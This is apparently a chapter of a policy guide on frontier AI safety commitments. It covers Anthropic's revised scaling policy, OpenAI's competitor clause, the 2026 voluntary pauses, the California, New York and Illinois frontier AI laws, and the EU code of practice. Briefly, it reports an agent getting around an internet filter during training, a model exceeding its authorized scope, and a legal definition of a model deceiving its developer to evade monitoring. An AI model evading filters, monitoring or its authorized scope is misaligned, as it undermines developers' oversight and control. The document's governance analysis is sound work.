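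The most public disputes have been about safety reports for individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, saying the release was experimental, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google said it was keeping. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August.

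It's difficult to call any of these a clear breach. The Seoul text asks for public transparency but sets no deadline for publishing a model's test results, and Google and OpenAI each relied on its own label for the release. A drafter can prevent this argument by making the report due on the day anyone outside the company can first use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

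Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, set stronger safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes a line that would require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Many people took this as a binding promise.

Anthropic took some expensive steps because of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, for its most capable models. To meet that standard it built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also admitted to small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting some standard techniques from other rounds.

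But Anthropic also changed the rules as it went along. After the late tests, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Each change had a reason, and Anthropic published them all. Still, someone who checked only compliance with the current version would have missed how the requirements had changed.

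Anthropic's promise to pause also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

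By early 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not passed the threshold for automating AI research, but that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the general promise to pause.

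Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights, however, has become a recommendation for the industry. The company promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

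- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

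Neither applies if three companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. A promise to pause would set Anthropic back the most in that situation, which is also the one that most worries people who study races between developers.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change mainly because the danger to the public depends on all developers, so a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may leave the world less safe. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would alert governments, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that newer models were out before the results came in. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned toward competitiveness. A company may also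 be unable to build some of the protections needed at higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also argue that if declaring that a model has passed a threshold means a very costly pause, the people who run the tests have a reason to conclude that it hasn't.

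Critics replied that the promise was valuable because it would have been embarrassing to break. An actual pause would also have been a convincing signal that Anthropic thought the danger was real, whereas few people will notice a paragraph in a long report where Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release. Some felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was. Others feared that the companies that had copied Anthropic's policy would now weaken theirs too. Williams and Freund also point out that if the underlying problem is competition, then by its own logic Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

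Williams and Freund share several of these worries but came to view the new version more favorably than they did at first. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last. That's persuasive if the company was never going to pause, but in that case the public understood the company's intentions less well than it thought for more than two years. Anyone who wins a similar promise should ask executives, before announcing it, what they would do if a less careful rival were three months ahead.

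Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It has roughly kept to this so far. One report came out in February, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic set these goals and graded its own progress, and outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report both covers very capable models and is heavily redacted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes the arrangement somewhat less dependent on the executives.

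### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI has a similar exception. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

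The conditions are better than an unconditional right to match competitors, because OpenAI can't use the clause in secret without violating its terms. But OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition. If other companies have similar clauses, one careless developer could also lead several of them to weaken their safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and that OpenAI and a second careful company both score 8. A careless developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI drops to 5, which is still more protective. The second company now has two competitors below it and drops to 6. A reformer who can't get such a clause removed could ask for an outside body to confirm the facts before the company uses it, and for the adjustment to expire after 90 days.

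### Pauses that no law required

Given this record, someone might expect companies never to slow down when it costs them money, but in 2026 several did.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that the company paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet strengthened controls. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned run until August 28.

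In September, an agent got around an internet filter during training. In response, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Soon after, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Six months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

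Nobody outside these companies knows what the delays cost. They were probably expensive for OpenAI, because Anthropic released a new model and Google announced one in the last ten days of September. No statute required any of the companies to stop. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a US senator were investigating it, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Since January, California law had also required OpenAI to follow its published framework.

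These cases are good evidence that executives will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that promises constrain companies, because executives decided on most of the pauses after an incident and no earlier commitment spelled them out. The August pause at OpenAI comes closest to a promise kept. The company's 2025 framework required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model at the critical level, and the company tightened its controls when it thought Astra might have reached that level. Anthropic's executives removed a duty to pause and then paused anyway, which suggests that the promise mattered less than what they believed at the time. Their decision is reassuring only while the same people are in charge and see the danger in the same way.

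### What makes a promise harder to withdraw

Reformers can draft a promise so that withdrawing from it is slower or more expensive, and the general law adds some protection of the same kind, but neither can prevent a company from withdrawing.

| Source of protection | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Staff, customers, journalists | The company can still go ahead |
| Contract term | The other party | The parties can renegotiate or let it lapse |
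| Deception law | The FTC, state attorneys general, sometimes customers | The company can usually change its policy for the future |
| Securities law | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission | Vague or hopeful statements rarely count |
| Negligence law | People whom a model has harmed | Only works after the harm |

A notice period would be a small burden, yet Anthropic's policy has none. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so employees and customers may learn of a weaker rule only on the day it starts to apply. A 60-day notice period would prevent that. The notice clause should also cover changes to itself, because otherwise the company could delete it first and then weaken other rules without notice. It should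 also stop a company from applying a weaker rule to a model already in training, when the temptation to weaken rules is greatest.

A contract gives at least one outsider a right to complain. For example, a bank that buys a developer's models could ask for this:

> The Supplier will not offer the Customer a new frontier model until it has completed the tests in Schedule B. The Supplier will give 60 days' notice before it removes a test from Schedule B. The Customer may then end this agreement and recover any fees it has paid in advance.

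The developer could still drop the test, but it would risk losing the customer. If a dozen large buyers had the same clause, the possible loss of business might influence the decision.

Deception law applies when a company's statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC has used it for years against companies that broke their privacy promises. It can usually seek fines only if a company violates an order the agency has already obtained. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately.

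The law punishes false statements much more effectively than it stops companies from changing their policies. A developer has a legal problem if its website advertises that outsiders test every model for biological risks and it has skipped the tests for the last two. It probably doesn't have one if it announces today that it will stop the tests next month. Who relied on the statement also matters. A hospital might have chosen its supplier because of the company's scaling policy, but a person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has probably never read it.

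Securities law becomes more relevant once a developer offers its shares to the public. Investors can sue over a false statement that was important to the value of their shares if the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. After a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company of misleading investors about the safety of its dams. Vale paid about $56 million to settle. Courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements, such as "we take safety seriously". A precise claim about what a company already does carries more legal risk, so reformers should ask companies to word their promises that way. The money goes to investors or the government, not to people harmed by a dangerous model.

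Those people would more likely sue for negligence, where, as Wildeford noted, courts look at common industry practice. This discourages a developer from dropping a test only while its competitors keep it, because its defense improves if they all drop it. Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as good enough, though. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs then didn't carry radios.

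A plaintiff can also use a company's own policy as evidence of what it thought was necessary. In many states, breaking an internal rule isn't negligence in itself, especially if the rule is stricter than the law. But a jury may give that distinction little weight if the company wrote "we will not release a model without this test" and then released one without it.

### Why liability can lead companies to promise less

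The legal risk of breaking a voluntary commitment can discourage companies from making ambitious or specific ones. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises five and runs five. The first has done more for safety, but it is the only one that broke its promise. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise five tests next time, or to make a vaguer commitment.

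Companies can also put their ambitious statements in separate documents from their enforceable ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework remains separate, and OpenAI says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework for its legal duties and a separate, voluntary scaling policy.

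The split could have innocent explanations. Different laws define catastrophic risk differently, and a company may want to update its own policy without rewriting a legal filing each time. Neither company has said that it is trying to avoid liability. But in practice, a state may be able to enforce the modest filing easily and have to argue about whether it can enforce the ambitious policy.

Reformers can reduce companies' incentive to promise less. They could propose that a company hasn't broken its promise if it reports a missed test within ten days of discovering it and runs the test within thirty. They could also ask for a short list of firm commitments and a separate list of goals, so that lawyers don't weaken every commitment to protect the company in case it doesn't carry out its most speculative plans. When executives agree to a reform, the reformer should ask which of the company's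 documents will include it.

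## Passing a state law

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it controlled the policy that contained the promise. A state can limit that control by requiring companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic voluntarily published the first such framework in September 2023. The first attempt to make frameworks compulsory, California's SB 1047, failed. California then required them of large developers in September 2025, New York did the same that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

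### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Besides meeting the shutdown requirement, developers had to write a safety protocol before training, hire an auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation did cause harm, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be $50 million if that computing power cost $500 million.

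OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based on better evidence.

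Newsom's objection that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and puts its main duties, including the framework requirement, only on developers with revenue above $500 million. It fits his other objection better because it demands much less. A reformer who had taken the veto message literally and extended the bill to small models would probably have gained more opponents without winning the governor's signature.

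### How SB 53 won the governor

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academic experts to propose a policy for frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then at the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025 and, PYMNTS reported, endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. The group considered training compute a useful threshold but preferred to combine it with other measures.

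*Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie Endowment study that Cuéllar helped write, describes the approach behind these recommendations. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, in the legislature. In July 2025 he proposed adding transparency duties for frontier developers and stronger whistleblower protections to it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill is meant to implement the expert report and is "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed the advice of experts he had chosen.

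| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Left out |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Left out |
| Duty of reasonable care, with penalties tied to harm | Left out; fines for breaking the act's own rules |
| Annual outside audits | Left out; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Left out |
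| Written safety protocol | Kept, as a published framework |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, with 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept, mainly for staff who work on risk |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Kept |

An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025 and greatly reduced the maximum fine. The report had called for outsiders to assess the companies' claims. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because the state depends mainly on the companies' own reports and on employees who speak up.

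Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, proposed the bill and worked for it, and a California Legislature analysis names them as the bill's source. A reformer without a lobbying operation should look for groups like these before approaching a legislator, because the legislator will need people to draft amendments quickly and find witnesses for hearings. Reformers can also approach Republicans. Democrats wrote the three laws that passed, but Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced a frontier AI bill in Michigan in 2025.

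Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly one year after his veto. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Setting an example for other states was attractive for a governor while Congress had passed no law of its own.

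### The framework clause in four texts

The easiest way to draft a law that companies can accept is to start from what they already do, because they can't easily call a duty unworkable if they have been carrying it out for two years. SB 53's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, say that the major developers have already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them disclose enough. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its present form, repeats the finding almost word for word. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Senate, also pointed to the companies' voluntary commitments in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*.

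The table compares Anthropic's first scaling policy with the three statutes.

| Subject | Anthropic, 2023 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | A promise to follow its own policy | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Same | Same, from January 1, 2028 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Levels set by Anthropic | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds | Describe this "in detail" | As in California |
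| When to test | After each fourfold increase in training scale, and every three months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training | Describe how test results lead to safeguards | Describe this "in detail" | As in California |
| Changes to the text | Board approves; published before they take effect | Published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |

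California's SB 53 requires every large developer to write about topics drawn from Anthropic's policy, but it doesn't require the commitments Anthropic made on them. The policy specified when the company would test and when it would pause. SB 53 contains neither rule, so a developer can comply with a framework that never calls for a pause. The law is also looser about changes, because it gives a developer up to 30 days to publish a revised framework, whereas Anthropic had promised to publish changes before acting on them.

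The legislators also added what Anthropic's policy couldn't provide. Every large developer must now have a framework, including companies that would have preferred not to write one. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Outsiders usually know nothing about a model at that stage.

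New York made two small changes to California's wording. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. If a framework says only, "We assess biological risks using appropriate methods," the company could argue that this describes an approach, but would struggle to defend it as a detailed account of how it handles the risk. New York also lets its AI office decide whether to accept a company's proposed schedule for the internal-use summaries, whereas in California the company chooses any reasonable schedule and tells the state.

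Illinois returned to California's wording on detail, so it did not adopt the improvement. It added the annual audit and requires machine-readable summaries of test results. Under the signed act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, officials who ask for an audit report receive it with the company's redactions.

A reformer who wants the law to do more than list topics could keep the ten topics and add one or two specific requirements, such as testing before every release or publishing any weaker rule before it takes effect. Several companies have already made similar promises, so the argument from existing practice would still apply.

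### Setting the thresholds

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also borrowed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the figure for reporting duties. President Trump has rescinded the order, but all three state laws still use the figure. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is one-tenth as high, at 10²⁵.

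A developer must count the operations used to modify a model as well as those used to train it. If it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws apply. Without this rule, a company could stay below the threshold by moving work into the later stages of training.

The revenue test then separates frontier developers into two groups. Those with revenue of $500 million or less must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Only larger developers need a framework. This protects small companies, whose complaints had helped the opposition to SB 1047, and lets a sponsor say truthfully that the main duties fall on a few corporations.

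But revenue is not a very good measure of danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing for two years. None of the three laws would require it to write a framework. A drafter could close this gap by also covering any company that spends more than a set amount on training.

The compute threshold may become too broad, because it will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

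### How New York's bill lost its release ban

The New York legislature passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a nearly unanimous vote in the Senate, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Assemblyman Alex Bores had introduced the bill. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reported that it would have barred developers from releasing models that they themselves found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

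Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, but only after negotiating changes with legislators. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a "chapter amendment" changing it in the next session. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The stronger text was therefore on the statute book for about three months. It was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so it may technically have been in force for about a week in March.

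The amendment repealed the first text and put a new one in its place, largely on the Californian model. Four losses matter most:

- The ban on risky releases disappeared.
- The maximum fines fell by 90 percent. *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives the original figures as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.
- Developers no longer have to keep records of their tests that would let outsiders repeat them, a duty that National Law Review lists in the June text. The attorney general also lost the right to see a company's unredacted protocol on request.
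- The definition of the protocol became weaker. An earlier text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, required protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. The final law requires only documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks.

The last change attracted the least attention but may be as important as the release ban. Under the earlier definition, the attorney general could have argued that a company's protocol was too weak to count as one. That argument will be much harder to make under the final law.

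Legislators did keep the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the amendment created a new AI office, which large developers pay for. The office can write rules and consider further reporting duties. This rulemaking power may be the most valuable part of the bargain, because the office can add requirements without a new vote in the legislature. It also makes the law's strength depend on who runs the office.

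Bores also faced opposition outside the legislature. Built In reports that several prominent AI companies have formed super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that its first target would be Bores, who was running for Congress. Hochul had not yet decided on his bill. No good evidence shows that the announcement influenced her, and she may have preferred California's version anyway. Still, a reformer should tell a potential sponsor about the risk of being targeted before the bill becomes public.

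### Why Illinois legislators hardly objected

In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a bill that closely followed California's. According to the Illinois General Assembly, it proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. The act that passed has the same name as her bill but a different number, SB 315, and does not include ILCompute.

The day after Edly-Allen's bill appeared, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could have received a large legal benefit for publishing documents that most of its competitors already published. Reformers who propose codifying a common practice should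 expect someone to ask for a similar reward.

SB 315 contains no such shield. The Senate passed it in May after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* reports the Senate vote as 52 to 5. The House vote was unanimous. OpenAI endorsed the bill, and Mondaq quotes the company calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country".

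Most of the bill required little new work from the large developers because they were already complying with California's law and preparing for New York's. The new requirement, an audit, would not start until 2028, and companies could avoid a separate state audit if a suitable federal rule existed by then.

On June 2, days after SB 315 passed, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the three state laws into a federal one and then displace state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Similar laws in three large states make that proposal more plausible, so OpenAI could sincerely support SB 315 and still hope that a federal law would soon replace it. The endorsement is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a state bill that went well beyond the shared template.

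Governor JB Pritzker had said he would sign the bill. At the ceremony he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. He and Newsom both presented their laws as a response to federal inaction, which is probably the best argument to make to a governor with national ambitions.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

The statutes differ more in what happens after something goes wrong than in what a framework must contain.

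| Duty or penalty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
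| Whistleblowers | Protects risk staff; large developers need an anonymous channel | No section on the subject | Much the same as California |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine under the main provisions | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can seek that fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

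The three laws share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If hackers copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of the definition, although a warning would be most useful then. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

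A drafter could improve this by requiring a report whenever an outsider gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights. Companies would file more reports, but they would have little basis for arguing that such a breach is too minor to report.

California's whistleblower rules bar a developer from punishing or silencing a covered employee who reports a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except that a report need not go to an officer or director it accuses.

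If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. These rules matter because a company usually controls most of the evidence about its own motives. The Illinois section, as the General Assembly published it before final passage, copies the anonymous channel and the monthly updates but not these two rules. It leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place.

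In both states, a "covered employee" is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a falsified test result may fall outside the definition. General employment law might still protect that person, but a frightened employee will find it hard to work out which law applies. A simpler rule would cover anyone who works for the developer, including contractors.

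Legal summaries sometimes get these points wrong. Mondaq lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states, but the amended RAISE Act has no such section. Mondaq also lists contractors as protected in Illinois, but the published text of the Illinois act does not mention them. National Law Review dates the Illinois duties on incidents and whistleblowers to 2028, but the act takes effect in January 2027 and its section on incidents sets no later date. A company that relied on that summary might start reporting incidents a year late.

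### The case against separate state laws

Investors and free-market groups argue that states should not regulate frontier developers at all. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for Andreessen Horowitz in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, make the constitutional argument. They say states should deal with harmful uses of AI within their borders and Congress should govern the national market. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down a state law if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. They warned that proposals in California and New York risked violating this doctrine.

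Courts apply this test cautiously. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. A frontier developer might still persuade a court that a framework brings Californians little benefit, but the pork decision suggests that costs outside the state won't be enough on their own to overturn a law.

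The practical objection is that companies will face a patchwork of conflicting rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer cites Colorado, where the governor asked Congress to override the state's AI law and legislators delayed it because of its costs. But that law covers systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and has little in common with a duty to publish a safety framework. Thierer's own organization, the R Street Institute, concedes in *AI Policy Contagion* that there are several different patchworks.

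The three frontier laws are mostly alike, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten framework topics. According to Mondaq, a single compliance program can cover all three states.

Suppose that in 2027 a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, that its model has caused a critical safety incident with no further danger to life. It must report the incident to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by March 16. It can send all three states the same report on Thursday. It must also file two registration statements and pay its share of two agencies' costs, which is a nuisance but not a serious burden for a company with revenue above $500 million.

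The state laws could stop agreeing if New York's office writes rules that no other state has, or if a fourth state chooses a different definition of an incident. Reformers can reduce this risk by copying the shared definitions exactly and changing only the duty they care about, as Illinois did with audits. California and New York also let their agencies accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, and California and Illinois bar cities from adding their own frontier rules.

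The objection about who should decide still applies when state laws have similar wording. If every large developer follows the rules of California, New York and Illinois, those states' legislators are in effect setting policy for people who can't vote for them. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but a weaker reason for states to do nothing while there isn't one.

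## Shaping the EU code of practice

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote the details of their frontier AI laws themselves, so each detail had to pass a vote and a governor's review. The European Union's AI Act states a few broad duties, and a separate code of practice describes how developers can meet them. Independent experts wrote the code, taking comments from companies and the public. Reformers can therefore change what developers are expected to do without getting the Act amended.

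### Four duties and a voluntary way to meet them

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. This group includes models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, can add smaller ones. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking about 18 models above this threshold, but only three above the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

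Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and attack.

These duties don't specify who should test a model, how long the tests should last or what result should stop a release. The code covers all three. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026.

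Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that developers who don't sign may face closer scrutiny. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory both test whether their models can help with biological weapons. The signatory can show the AI Office that it followed the code's rules on testing. The non-signatory must first convince officials that its own method is good enough, and then show that it followed that method.

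Signing doesn't guarantee protection from enforcement, though. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that signed and later withdrew would still have all four duties, so it would gain less by withdrawing than by dropping a purely voluntary promise.

### Who wrote the code

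The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and draft the text. They could not have financial interests in the companies. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on company governance. The fourth group dealt with transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society organizations.

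| Date | Step | Deadline for comments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Public consultation closed, with 427 submissions | |
| November 14, 2024 | First draft, which drew 354 submissions | November 28 |
| December 2024 | Second draft | January 15, 2025 |
| March 11, 2025 | Third draft | March 30 |
| July 10, 2025 | Final code | |

The comment periods were short, and one ran through the Christmas holidays. Participants had less than three weeks to analyze the third draft and respond. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which began on October 23, 2024, before there was a draft. Companies with full-time policy staff could use this process much more easily than anyone else.

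Participants could see some of the effects of their comments. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs added notes explaining what they had changed and which objections had prompted the changes, something legislators rarely do.

The Act required the code by May 2, 2025, but the code came out ten weeks late, only 23 days before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the signatories in August 2025. Dividing the code into chapters probably helped the safety rules, because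 xAI could accept them while rejecting the copyright chapter.

### How outside evaluation became a requirement

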